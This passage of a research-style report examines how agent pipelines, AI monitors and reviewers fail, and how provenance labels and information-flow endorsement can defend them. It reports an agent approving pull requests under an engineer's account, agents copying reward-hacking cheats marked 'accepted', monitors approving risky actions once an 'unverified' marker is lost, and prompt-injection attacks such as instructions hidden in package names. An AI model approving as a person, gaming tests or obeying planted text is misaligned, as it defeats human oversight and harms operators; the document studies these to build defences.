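Signed-off-by also serves a different purpose from a GitHub approval. It comes from the person submitting a patch and mainly concerns the patch's origin, while an approval comes from a reviewer. The kernel's rule therefore can't replace a second opinion, but it has the advantage of settling in advance what the line means and who may write it. An agent that adds a Signed-off-by line breaks a written rule, whereas the Bashi AI agent that submitted an approval as Manji was following the intended workflow.

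The Linux kernel's policy on AI code is hard to enforce because a Signed-off-by line is ordinary text, and an agent with access to a developer's computer could type one. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), kernel developer Sasha Levin promised to put the policy in writing after the 2025 Maintainers Summit, but did not commit to enforcing it. The line also identifies someone who has accepted responsibility for reading the code, but can't prove that they read it.

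The kernel's instructions for AI-assisted bug fixes also require an assistant to say explicitly if it could not build or test a fix, or could not reproduce the bug. The assistant must never send anything itself. The document explains that maintainers lose too much time on unverified reports. In the file-transfer example, the instruction to disclose unfinished checks would have required the triage agent to write in the ticket that nobody had confirmed the advice with the support desk.

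### Remedies and what they leave open

Manji ends with a checklist for teams whose agents use GitHub. Bashi AI had put only one item into practice during the study, the corrected merge script, so the others are untested proposals. The main ones are:

| Remedy | What it would achieve | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Give each agent its own account and require approval from a listed person | An agent's approval would no longer satisfy the rule | Whether the person examined the change |
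| Require someone other than the last person to push to approve the final revision | Nobody could push a late change and approve it alone | Whether GitHub counts a routine branch update as such a push |
| Put a session identifier in every review and merge | Investigators could find the session behind an action | Whether the identifier is true, if the agent writes it |
| Apply the rules to working branches too | Old approvals would not carry over there | Whether the reviewer considered how the combined changes interact |
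| Make merge scripts read the required check for the exact revision | A misleading summary could not hide a failure | What the check tested at the time |
| Recompute the core gate property on a schedule | The team would discover merges that escaped the rule | Who decided, since all 71 merges would pass again |
| Log every change to the protection rules, with its author and reason | Auditors could see when the rules were off | Whether the reason was good |

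Separate accounts matter most for the 71 approvals, but they are not enough alone. On GitHub, the permission to open pull requests also lets an account submit reviews, so an agent with its own account could still give an approval that counts. Manji's solution is to list the people responsible for each part of the code in a code-owners file and require one of them to approve. Agents could still comment and review, but their approvals would not meet the requirement.

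This works only if agents can't use the listed people's accounts. If Manji had created separate accounts but left his own login available to his sessions, an agent could still have approved as him. He therefore recommends that only people be able to use the approval credentials or change the protection rules. A record of who decided needs the same separation, because if an agent can write "Manji approved this" into it, the entry shows only what the agent claimed.

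Copilot has a separate account, so a reader can distinguish its approvals from a person's. A company that enables these approvals has chosen to let a model's approval count, so it should tell its auditor that a model gives some of the required approvals, and on which paths. Manji notes that Anthropic's own review agents comment on nearly every internal pull request but do not approve them.

Manji advises teams to define what an approval means even when a person gives it. According to E1's description, a person's approval at Bashi AI means that they checked the agents' findings and accepted the change, not that they read every line. An auditor may find that sufficient for a change to the colour of a button but not for one that switches off a certificate check.

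## Experiments on handoffs that lose the word "unverified"

At Bashi AI, an engineer approved two changes on one condition, but the merge rule checked only for the word APPROVED. Agents that summarise one another's work can lose qualifications in a similar way. Hu measured what happens when a handoff omits that a claim is unverified.

### The same request with four notes

The reviewers in Hu's experiments are "monitors", language models that read a requested action and a short note about it, then answer APPROVE or REFUSE. Hu wrote 40 risky actions, such as issuing a $480 refund or switching off multi-factor login for a service account. Each would be legitimate with verified authorisation, but a monitor should refuse or escalate it if someone has only claimed to have that authorisation. Another 16 actions were safe and routine, such as restarting a test server that returns errors.

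Each monitor saw every action under four conditions:

| Condition | Note about authorisation |
|---|---|
| No claim | None |
| Marker visible | "(UNVERIFIED) Planner-Agent asserts that this action is authorized" |
| Marker lost | "this action is authorized" |
| Verified | "VERIFIED: this action is authorized" |

Hu defines the status-loss effect as

Δ_status = p_lost − p_visible

where p_lost is the average approval rate with the marker lost and p_visible is the rate with the marker visible. A positive value means that the monitor approves more often once the warning has gone. For the 40 risky actions, the approval rates were (in %, with the effect in percentage points):

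| Monitor | No claim | Marker visible | Marker lost | Verified | Δ_status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 67.3 | 78.1 | 85.4 | 80.6 | 7.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 47.0 | 83.0 | 91.1 | 95.0 | 8.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4.0 | 99.4 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.5 | 49.5 | 87.9 | 93.5 | 38.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75.1 | 8.9 | 97.5 | 97.8 | 88.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.3 | 5.2 | 60.1 | 60.9 | 54.9 |
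| Mistral-7B | 91.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 30.4 | 64.8 | 87.6 | 86.3 | 22.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.2 | 88.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 11.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.5 | 6.0 | 98.5 | 100.0 | 92.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.0 | 48.0 | 99.5 | 100.0 | 51.5 |

Without the word "unverified", Llama-3.1-8B approved 60% of the risky actions instead of 5%, and Qwen2.5-14B approved 98% instead of 9%. Both models approved a bare claim that the action was "authorized" about as often as the claim marked VERIFIED.

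A monitor can show a small status-loss effect without being careful, because it may already ignore the marker. Qwen2.5-3B approved 4% of the risky actions with no claim and 99% with a claim plainly marked UNVERIFIED, so removing the marker could barely raise its approval rate.

The marker also made some monitors more cautious about safe actions. Llama-3.1-8B's approval of safe actions fell from 70% to 40%, so part of its low approval of risky actions was general caution rather than an ability to tell the two groups apart.

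The marker-lost note also omits who made the claim, so Hu tested the wording separately. On Qwen2.5-14B, approval was 98% with no marker, 87% with "requester-reported", 16% with UNVERIFIED and 0% with an explicit warning. Naming the source of a claim was a poor substitute for stating that nobody had checked it. In the file-transfer example, a ticket beginning "the customer reports" would be more accurate than one stating the support desk's advice as fact, but a monitor like this one might well approve the patch anyway.

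A monitor that receives only "this action is authorized" can't detect that the planner's earlier note included a warning, because the handoff dropped it. Hu's result is therefore mainly about record-keeping, and a more capable monitor reading the same incomplete note would miss the same warning. It could refuse every request without proof of authorisation, but then it would need a record of which requests have proof.

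### How summaries and stored notes lose the status

Hu removed the "unverified" marker by hand in the controlled test, then checked whether ordinary agents also remove it. Five models summarised marked claims for another agent, and five compressed them into short notes for storage. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 independently judged whether each summary or note still conveyed that the authorisation was unverified.

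The summarisers lost the "unverified" status outright in 10–13% of 60 summaries, and nearly all the losses came from the smallest summariser, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The memory compressors lost it in 36% to 90% of their notes, depending on the model. Searching for the literal word UNVERIFIED would have put their loss rate at 60% to 100%, because some notes kept the meaning in other words.

Smaller models were unreliable at this audit. GPT-4o-mini counted 75% of the summaries as having lost the status, roughly six times too many, while Qwen2.5-7B labeled none of the stored notes as losses. A company that monitors its handoffs with a small model could therefore badly overcount or undercount these losses.

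Hu then joined the steps. One agent proposed an action with a marked claim, Qwen2.5-1.5B summarised it, Qwen2.5-7B compressed the summary, and a monitor decided:

| Monitor | Risky actions approved: marker intact | Risky actions approved: after the pipeline | Safe actions rejected: marker intact | Safe actions rejected: after the pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5% | 81% | 57% | 0% |
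| Qwen2.5-7B | 4% | 67% | 47% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0% | 57% | 100% | 0% |

Losing the "unverified" marker made the monitors less cautious but no better at distinguishing safe actions from risky ones. With the marker intact, Qwen2.5-14B refused all the safe actions. After the pipeline removed it, the model approved all the safe actions and most of the risky ones. Someone who measured only how often the monitors obstructed legitimate work would see a great improvement.

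Because Qwen2.5-1.5B was the least faithful summariser, Hu repeated the test with Llama-3.1-8B in its place. Llama kept wording about the status in 98% of cases, up from 59% with Qwen, but approval of risky actions fell only from 58% to 48% on one monitor and from 53% to 43% on another. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so even that improvement is doubtful. Typical summaries stated the authorisation as the main point and put the caveat at the end, as in "is authorized and within policy. Verification not available." A check that only looks for the warning would pass such a summary, although the warning has lost much of its effect.

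Putting the status in a separate field did not reliably protect it either. When the summariser received the status as a JSON field, Qwen2.5-7B preserved it in 85–88% of cases, but Llama-3.1-8B did so in only 10%. When the status was in ordinary prose, Qwen preserved it in 20–25% of cases and Llama in 100%. The result depended on how each model rewrote its input. Hu concludes that systems should carry the status as structured data attached to the claim, but did not build such a system. The JSON result suggests that ordinary software should copy the field past the summariser so that the summariser cannot rewrite it.

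Wu and Gong (2026), in *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment*, similarly recommend attaching confidentiality labels to the source of the information, so that they still apply after the wording changes. They call the loss of such a label when a model paraphrases text "semantic laundering". In their example, "Fixed critical bug in Project Titan authentication" becomes "Improved login security" after two rewrites, and a filter that looks for the secret name Titan finds nothing.

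### Repairs by instruction and the limits of Hu's study

Hu tested a simpler repair by instructing the monitor to treat an action as authorised only if someone had verified the authorisation, and otherwise to refuse or escalate. The status-loss effect disappeared on Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B but grew on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Llama-3.1-8B became much more likely to refuse safe actions whose authorisation was marked as verified, even though the instruction allowed them. A company could use such an instruction, but would have to test it on its own monitor with both risky and safe requests.

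Nine of the eleven monitors have 14 billion parameters or fewer, and several are old by the standards of late 2026, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current products. But the largest status-loss effect was on one of the newer models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Hu also wrote the 56 actions by hand and made them borderline on purpose, which isolates the effect but exaggerates how often a decision would depend on one word.

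The effect was smaller on requests from two published safety benchmarks. Dropping the marker raised average approval from 22.5% to 29.8% for harmful prompts in WildGuard, and from 62.9% to 73.5% for unsafe agent actions in ATBench. The notes in these tests still attributed the claim to a supervisor, so the tests do not directly repeat the main one.

There is separate evidence that newer models also make claims sound more certain. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models rewrite single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. Most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the expressed certainty as to lower it. Repeated paraphrasing made this worse for the medical sentences. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of them after one paraphrase and 40% after five. Asking the models to preserve certainty helped but did not solve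 the problem. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) found a related fault in research agents, which often state conclusions more firmly than the evidence they cite supports.

### Carrying provenance fields between agents

Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested whether a claim survives better when its provenance is passed along with it. They used claims from the fact-checking dataset FEVER that the available evidence neither supports nor contradicts. Each claim passed through five agents. Each agent had to write "a concise verified summary" for the next but received nothing to verify the claim with.

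In the baseline, an agent received only the previous agent's text. In the other version it received and returned a structured record with the claim, its support status, source, evidence and history. Cao and Dou ran both versions with one model at all five stages, repeating this for five models, and with the five models in a fixed sequence. A second program judged whether the final text still expressed the original claim:

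| Models | What each agent received | Claims unchanged after five agents | Average share of statements without support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model throughout | Text only | 62.67% | 31.1% |
| Same model throughout | Text and provenance | 96.95% | 2.1% |
| Five different models | Text only | 31.33% | 59.0% |
| Five different models | Text and provenance | 95.73% | 2.9% |

The last column counts statements the agents made up, meaning those in the final text that neither the original claim nor the supplied evidence supports.

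This is a large improvement, though the experiment doesn't show which part of the record caused it. Returning a claim in its own field may encourage a model to copy it, whatever the other fields contain. The models were also small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

The provenance was preserved less reliably than the claims. At the fourth stage of the mixed sequence, Mistral 7B returned the complete provenance in only 64.60% of cases. The next model scored 99.93%, but this doesn't mean it recovered the lost information, because each score compares an agent's output only with the record that agent received. The scores therefore don't measure whether the provenance survived the whole chain.

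Cao and Dou acknowledge that their framework does not verify claims or stop them. In the file-transfer example, it would help the customer's sentence reach the release agent accurately, with a note that nobody had confirmed it. The release agent would still need a rule for handling unconfirmed advice. The experiment did not test whether the extra fields changed how agents acted.

### How an accepted cheat spreads

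Agents can misread a verdict even when the record preserves it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with AI agents that solved programming problems. Each problem had one deliberately wrong test, which every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade code written specially to pass a test. An honest agent could submit a correct solution that failed, or stop and report the faulty test. An agent could cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

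In one experiment, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code. Software marked each submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" otherwise. Of the agents that saw a cheating submission marked "accepted", 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The label was accurate, since the code had passed the tests, but it was no evidence that the code followed the rules. In their written reasoning, agents often treated the label as permission to cheat.

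Vaid varied the label while keeping the code the same. In one experiment, 96% of agents copied the cheat when it was labelled as accepted. With an added line that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheating agent, 68% still copied it. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and decided on the label. It approved 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record also cheated.

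The reviewer's verdicts were nearly perfect. The problem was that the record still showed the next agent the rejected cheat, including working code for passing an otherwise impossible test. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected work from the shared record would stop the copying. Removing it would make sense for agents that only need finished work to build on, but auditors would still need a copy.

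Warnings worked better before a cheat was accepted than after. When an honest agent posted a warning in the team's chat about the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, and 82% cheated if it was marked "accepted". If a reviewer passes an item first and adds its doubts later, the next agents may therefore ignore those doubts.

Most of these experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, and Vaid usually planted the first cheat. The behaviour is not universal, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The tasks also could not be passed honestly, which gave agents more reason to break the rule than they would have in most programming work.

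### Whether crossing a tool boundary adds warrant

Hu's and Vaid's agents gave a claim or a piece of code more credit than the evidence justified. In *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, Romanchuk and Bondar argue that the usual design of agent systems makes this unavoidable. They say a step adds justification for a claim only if it contributes new observations or new rules of inference whose correctness has some outside basis, such as a mathematical proof. Passing a claim through a tool does not, by itself, contribute either.

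Their argument rests on three assumptions about an agent system:

1. It treats statements from agents and from tools as interchangeable.
2. It accepts every tool result as an observation.
3. It lets statements generated by models affect how firmly it may assert other statements.

Suppose an agent makes a claim and checks it by calling a tool that is itself another language model. The system records the second model's opinion as an observation and raises the status of the claim, even though nobody has observed anything new. One generated statement has licensed another, which Romanchuk and Bondar call self-licensing. In their example, an "analyst" agent recommends giving a task priority, a "validator" agent replies that the analysis is correct, and the system files the reply as evidence and marks the recommendation "validated".

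According to Romanchuk and Bondar, a better second model would not help, because it would still produce statements and not observations. They propose dividing tools into three classes:

- Observers report on the state of the world, as a sensor or a database query does.
- Computations transform existing observations in a fixed way, for example by sorting them.
- Generators produce new statements, as language models do, and the system may not count their output as observations.

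In the file-transfer example, the reviewer model is a generator, while a search of the support desk's records would be an observer. But a query of the ticket database would also be an observer, and it would return the customer's own sentence. This would show the release agent that the ticket contains the advice, but not that the support desk gave it.

One experiment bears on whether agents trust a statement more because a tool returned it. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, secretly altered the results of three tools and measured how often 14 models used the false content in their answers. When the errors were plausible, the average rate was 68.0% for web search, 40.1% for summaries by another model and 35.5% for a program that ran calculations.

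They also gave the models the same false content as a user message or as background text. The models accepted errors in calculations much more often when they came from the tool. With the summaries, the models readily accepted the errors in all three forms, at similar rates. So they gave extra trust to tool output from a calculator, which is usually reliable, but not noticeably to tool output from another language model.

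Romanchuk and Bondar's argument goes too far if it means that a model's verdict can never be evidence. A company can test a reviewer model on patches whose faults the company already knows, and measure what share of the good and bad ones the model passes. Those rates have a basis outside the model. If the model passes a larger share of good patches than of bad ones, its approval of a particular patch is new evidence that the patch is good.

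The reason to trust a reviewer's pass is the measured difference between its verdicts on good and bad items, not the tool boundary. If nobody has tested the reviewer, we don't know how much weight its pass deserves, however capable the model is.

The reviewer's approval rate also has to depend on whether the claim in question is true. The reviewer in the file-transfer example can distinguish patches that match the ticket from patches that don't. But it reads the same ticket whether or not the support desk gave the advice, so it passes the patch equally often in both cases. Its approval is therefore evidence only that the patch matches the ticket. If the release agent also takes the approval as evidence that the support desk gave the advice, it is treating the customer's unverified claim as verified.

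### What a pass is worth

The weight of a pass follows from Bayes' rule. Let b be the share of items that are bad, m the share of bad items the reviewer passes by mistake, and g the share of good items it passes. Among the items that pass, the share that are bad is

b·m / (b·m + (1 − b)·g)

If 200 of 10,000 patches (2%) are bad, a reviewer that passes 20% of bad patches and 95% of good ones will pass 40 bad patches and 9,310 good ones. Of the 9,350 passed patches, 0.43% are bad, so a passed patch is about a fifth as likely to be bad as an unreviewed one.

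A second reviewer can improve on this a great deal or not at all:

| Review | Bad patches passed | Good patches passed | Share of passed patches that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 9,800 | 2% |
| One reviewer | 40 | 9,310 | 0.43% |
| Two independent reviewers, both must pass | 8 | about 8,845 | 0.09% |
| A second reviewer that repeats the first verdict | 40 | 9,310 | 0.43% |
| One reviewer, bad patches crafted to pass as often as good ones | 190 | 9,310 | 2% |

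"Independent" here means that the second reviewer is no more likely to miss a bad patch when the first one has missed it. Language models rarely meet that condition. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models judge which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different companies and were right 91–93% of the time on one benchmark. But their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical errors. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

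If that correlation applied to both kinds of error in the patch example, two reviewers would pass about 26 bad patches instead of 8. The share of bad patches would be about 0.28%, roughly three times the 0.09% for independent reviewers. This is only an illustration, because judging responses is a different task from reviewing patches, but it shows how much the lower figure depends on the reviewers being independent.

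Adding more reviewers doesn't solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is roughly

n / (1 + (n − 1)·ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ the average correlation of their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was worth 2.18 votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time.

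Choosing dissimilar models helps somewhat. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker open-weight models to six leading ones, the panel went from the equivalent of 1.88 independent votes to 3.83. But a majority vote of the three strongest models alone was slightly more accurate than the larger panel's, at 93.3% against 91.5%, so a company shouldn't pursue independence without regard to accuracy. A second reviewer with different evidence, such as the support desk's records, may be more useful than one with different training.

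The last row of the table matters most for untrusted content. The 20% miss rate describes the bad patches in the company's test set. If an attacker learns to write bad patches that pass 95% of the time, the verdict no longer separates good patches from bad ones, and the risk returns to 2%. The reviewer's record on the test set would not change. Robust endorsement is the question of whether a check can be made hard to influence in this way.

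An attacker without such skill can also get a bad patch approved by trying repeatedly. If each bad patch has a 20% chance of passing and the attempts are independent, at least one of five will pass about 67% of the time. A pipeline should count earlier rejections from the same source, because a pass on the fifth attempt is weaker evidence that a patch is good than a pass on the first.

The share of bad items matters as much as the reviewer's error rates. If 20% of patches were bad instead of 2%, 5% of the patches the same reviewer passed would be bad. A reviewer usually can't measure this share for every pipeline that might use its verdict. It can report how often it passed bad and good items in testing, what kind of items they were, and what kind of attack it was tested against. Whoever relies on the verdict has to estimate the share of bad items themselves, and their estimate should be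 higher for patches that began with a stranger's bug report than for those that began with the company's own engineers.

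## When a check may turn untrusted data into trusted data

Information-flow control tracks where data came from instead of judging its content, so it doesn't depend on a reviewer's error rates. It also restricts where a program may start treating untrusted data as trusted. Computer security researchers worked out most of its rules long before language models, for programs that handle passwords, bids and other people's code.

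### How labels spread through a program

As explained earlier, data carries a label, T for trusted or U for untrusted, and a result takes the least trusted label among its inputs. For a step that computes y from x₁ to xₙ, this means:

label(y) = label(x₁) ⊔ … ⊔ label(xₙ)

In the file-transfer example, two steps are enough to make the patch untrusted:

ticket = summarise(bug_report), so its label is U

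patch = write_patch(source_code, ticket), so its label is T ⊔ U = U

Data can also influence a result without appearing in it. Suppose the release agent has two settings files, both written by the company's engineers, and picks the looser one because the bug report mentions an internal network. The stranger who wrote the report has then influenced which file the agent uses, even though the file contains none of the stranger's text. Information-flow systems therefore keep a label for the program's current position, called the program-counter label or pc. When a program branches on untrusted data, pc becomes U, and everything the program computes inside the branch is also labeled U.

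A program that follows these rules without exception has a property called noninterference, which means that untrusted inputs cannot affect trusted outputs (integrity) and secrets cannot affect public outputs (secrecy). Few useful systems can meet either standard. A login page, for example, has to reveal whether a password was right. Programs therefore need explicit exceptions, which are endorsement, which raises a value's integrity, and declassification, which makes a secret value less secret. Since only endorsement can raise integrity, an auditor can search a program for every place where it happens.

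### Who controls the exception

Zdancewic and Myers (2001), in *Robust declassification*, studied exceptions for secrets. They wanted an attacker who interferes with a system to learn no more than one who only watches it. Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic (2006), in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, applied the idea to programs such as this one, where z is secret and y is public:

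if x then y := declassify(z)

An attacker who can change x controls whether the program releases anything, and one who can copy a different secret into z controls what it releases. The declassification is robust only if the attacker can do neither. When it is robust, an engineer can check that the program releases the right information when nobody interferes, without considering every possible attack.

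Myers and colleagues also added an `endorse` operation, which returns the same value with a higher integrity label. Attackers' code may not use it, and neither may trusted code inside a branch that depends on untrusted data. They justify this rule with a program in which the attacker sets a variable that determines whether another of the attacker's values gets endorsed. The endorsed value then triggers the release of a secret.

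The core condition for endorsement is that an attacker must not be able to decide what gets endorsed. This doesn't mean that the attacker can have no say in the value. In the game of Battleship, one of the paper's examples, the opponent picks a square and the program has to reveal whether a ship is there. The program endorses the opponent's move because any move is acceptable, provided that it reveals only one square per turn. To model this, Myers and colleagues treat an endorsed value as if it could be anything at all. (They acknowledge that this definition accepts some insecure programs, although their automatic checker rejects the ones they found.)

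This suggests testing an agent pipeline by asking whether the operator would accept any value that an attacker could get through the check. In Battleship, the answer is yes. The file-transfer company would not accept every patch that an attacker could get past its reviewer, so it needs a check that lets through only acceptable patches. Its present check fails the core condition because the reviewer compares the patch with the ticket, and the ticket repeats what the customer wrote. An attacker who files the bug report therefore influences both the patch and the standard for judging it.

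### Endorsing a value that its supplier could not read

In *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control*, Cecchetti, Myers and Arden (2017) found another way to abuse endorsement. A password checker has to endorse the user's guess before it can reveal whether the guess was right. In their faulty checker, other code can pass in the stored password itself as the guess, so an attacker can log in without knowing it. Earlier information-flow rules accepted this program.

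Another of their examples is a sealed-bid auction. Bob can't read Alice's bid, but he can submit a bid defined as "Alice's bid plus one". If the auctioneer endorses that bid, Bob always wins at the lowest possible price.

In both cases someone supplies a value they could not have read. Cecchetti and colleagues therefore allow only transparent endorsement, where a program may endorse a value only if whoever supplied it could read it. They combine this rule with robust declassification and call the result nonmalleable information flow. The name comes from cryptography, where an encryption scheme is malleable if someone can turn one encrypted message into a related one.

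An agent that tries to be helpful could easily break the transparency rule. Suppose the file-transfer company changes a customer's settings only if the customer quotes their contract number. An impostor writes, "My contract number is the one in your records," and the triage agent looks it up and fills it in. The next step compares the number with the records and finds a match. Under the transparency rule, the company would not endorse this number, because the impostor never had access to it.

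Researchers are still discussing the mathematics behind these conditions. *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real–Ideal Paradigm* (2026) argues that one formalism for what an attacker learns has not generalised well to programming languages or to nonmalleable information flow. This criticism concerns the formal definitions, which the password and auction examples don't depend on.

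### What `endorse` changes in the LLMbda calculus

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, present LLMbda, a small programming language for agents in which calling a language model is a basic operation and every value has a label. The simplest labels are sets that can contain U for untrusted and S for secret. The empty set means trusted and public, and joining two labels means taking their union. Garby and colleagues proved LLMbda's security properties in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

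They wanted proofs because label tracking is easy to get wrong. CaMeL, an earlier agent design, raises a variable's label only on the branch that the program takes. Suppose a program changes a variable if a bank balance is low and leaves it alone if the balance is high. When the balance is high, the variable keeps its public label, even though anyone who sees that it hasn't changed can infer that the balance is high.

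In LLMbda, `endorse` takes a target label and a value. Leaving aside any label on the target itself, the label of the result is

pc ⊔ ⟨integrity of the target, secrecy of the value⟩

Garby and colleagues run small programs that show what this means:

| What the program endorses | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An untrusted value | The same value, now trusted | Only the integrity label changes |
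| A secret password | The same password, still secret | The secrecy part comes from the value, not the target |
| An untrusted value, in a branch that untrusted data selected | The same value, still untrusted | The result also takes the label pc, which is U here |

Endorsement changes a value's label but not the value itself, so it doesn't remove anything harmful. If an endorsed ticket contains a planted instruction, the next model still reads that instruction, but the harness now treats the ticket as trusted.

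Garby and colleagues proved that endorsement also can't be used to leak secrets, whatever untrusted inputs an attacker chooses and whatever the program endorses. The exception is what someone could infer from a run that never finishes.

The last row of the table matters when agents write code, because an attacker might get a model to write a program that endorses the attacker's own data. If the model wrote the program after reading untrusted text, the program runs with pc at U, so its endorsements have no effect.

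A chain of endorsements can defeat this protection. If an earlier step has endorsed the attacker's text, code that a model writes from that text runs with a trusted pc, so any endorsements in the code take effect. In the file-transfer pipeline, a step that endorsed the whole ticket would have the same effect on everything derived from the ticket.

To block such chains, Garby and colleagues add a permanent mark, E, to every endorsed value and provide a version of `endorse` that rejects values with this mark. Model-written code may use only that version. Garby and colleagues haven't formally proved what this restriction achieves. The mark also lets later steps distinguish endorsed data from data that was trusted from the start.

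They also describe a version that endorses only values from a fixed list. With n possible values, the attacker can pass on at most log₂ n bits, so a model that sorts emails into eight categories gives the sender at most three bits of influence. This keeps planted sentences out, but it doesn't limit the harm a wrong answer can do. A wrong answer to the yes-or-no question "Is the certificate check unnecessary on internal networks?" would be enough to get the check removed.

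### Deriving the expected value before seeing the candidate

Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026), in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, built an endorsement check for agents that operate a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. Labelling is difficult for these agents because one screen can show an application's own buttons next to a stranger's post. Their system, SA-CUA, splits the work between two models. The planner chooses every action but sees only the parts of the screenshot that software recognises as trusted, with the rest blacked out. The quarantined model sees the whole screen but can't act.

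Suppose a user asks for a Python package that prints coloured output in the terminal, and a forum post recommends one called `termcolor`. SA-CUA could handle the name like this:

1. The planner asks the quarantined model for a package name. The model finds `termcolor` in the post, but the planner gets only a placeholder for it.
2. A component that has not seen the name works out what to expect, using only trusted sources. Here the planner can use what it already knows about Python packages.
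3. Ordinary software compares the name with the expectation, with no model involved.
4. If they match, the name becomes trusted, and the planner can read it and install the package.

If an attacker has edited the post to recommend a malicious package, the comparison fails and the agent doesn't install the package. The attacker can still stop the task this way.

The expectation may also be a set of values or a pattern, in which case the attacker can choose any value that fits. For instance, if the user would accept any release of a package newer than 2.31.0, the post's author can still steer the agent towards a particular one. As in Battleship, such a check is safe only if every value that fits is acceptable.

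The source of the expectation depends on the kind of value:

| Value to endorse | Where the expectation comes from |
|---|---|
| A package that the user named | The user's instruction |
| A package that the user described | The planner's own knowledge or a trusted outside source |
| An email recipient | The user's contact book |
| A shell command | The effects that the task authorised, with a separate check on each part of the command |

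SA-CUA never endorses free text, because no trusted source could predict it. Its endorsements are also narrow. If the user asks about an email from a colleague, the agent may endorse the sender's address without endorsing the email's contents.

### Why a second model's opinion fails the condition

Seip and colleagues reject the simpler check of showing the name to another model and asking whether it is the right package, because a package name can contain text meant to persuade the model. Their example begins "this-is-the-right-package" and continues with an instruction to send data somewhere. The model has to read the name to judge it, so an attacker who chooses the name can influence the decision, even if a better model may be fooled less often.

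The order of events matters more than whether a model is involved. A model's answer to "Which package prints coloured output?" can serve as the expectation if the model produces it before receiving the forum post. If the model already has the package name from the post, the attacker may have influenced the answer.

By this standard, the reviewer model in the file-transfer example can't perform a robust endorsement, because it reads a patch and a ticket that an attacker may have influenced. Its pass can still count as statistical evidence if someone has measured its error rates.

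The company could robustly check the claim about the support desk by having a program look up the desk's guidance on certificate checks and compare it with the claim in the ticket. The program must choose the record itself, because a link in the ticket could lead to a page the customer wrote. A match would endorse only the claim that the desk gave this advice.

The patch is harder to check, because nobody can derive the correct code beforehand and compare the patch with it. But the company can set limits in advance, such as the rule suggested earlier that holds every patch touching the certificate check until a person has looked at it. Its engineers could also list the files that a fix for an upload problem may change, though a harmful change inside those files would still pass.

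### Attacks and completed tasks

Seip and colleagues tested SA-CUA on 185 tasks that contained attacks:

- In 42 tasks adapted from the WASP benchmark, the agent could do its job without reading the attacker's text.
- In 65 tasks adapted from RedTeamCUA, the attacker's text described a harmful action as a necessary step in the job.
- In 78 new tasks, the attacker replaced a value that the job needed, for example with a lookalike email address or a malicious copy of a software repository.

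They compared SA-CUA with an unprotected agent and with CaMeL-CUA, a version of CaMeL for computer use that writes its whole plan in advance. Two further sets of tasks, OSWorld and UCM-B, contained no attacks. The figures are percentages:

| Tasks | Planner model | Attacks that succeeded on the unprotected agent | Completed: unprotected | Completed: CaMeL-CUA | Completed: SA-CUA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
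| WASP | Qwen3.8-27B | 4.8 | 81.7 | 61.1 | 88.9 |
| WASP | GPT-5.6-Luna | 7.1 | 97.6 | 73.8 | 100.0 |
| RedTeamCUA | Qwen3.8-27B | 46.2 | 95.4 | 18.5 | 86.2 |
| RedTeamCUA | GPT-5.6-Luna | 38.5 | 98.5 | 27.7 | 81.5 |
| Replaced values | Qwen3.8-27B | 43.6 | 53.4 | 18.8 | 50.9 |
| Replaced values | GPT-5.6-Luna | 38.5 | 60.3 | 29.5 | 69.2 |
| OSWorld, no attacks | Qwen3.8-27B | – | 58.3 | 8.3 | 30.6 |
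| OSWorld, no attacks | GPT-5.6-Luna | – | 58.3 | 8.3 | 38.9 |
| UCM-B, no attacks | Qwen3.8-27B | – | 90.9 | 9.1 | 50.5 |
| UCM-B, no attacks | GPT-5.6-Luna | – | 91.9 | 19.2 | 49.5 |

No attack succeeded against SA-CUA or CaMeL-CUA. The tasks with replaced values are the most relevant to endorsement, because a lookalike address is still a valid address and passes any check on the type of answer. CaMeL-CUA's only defence against such a swap is asking the user, but it failed most of these tasks, so it probably often stopped before it could use the attacker's value. Its perfect security score is therefore weaker evidence than SA-CUA's.

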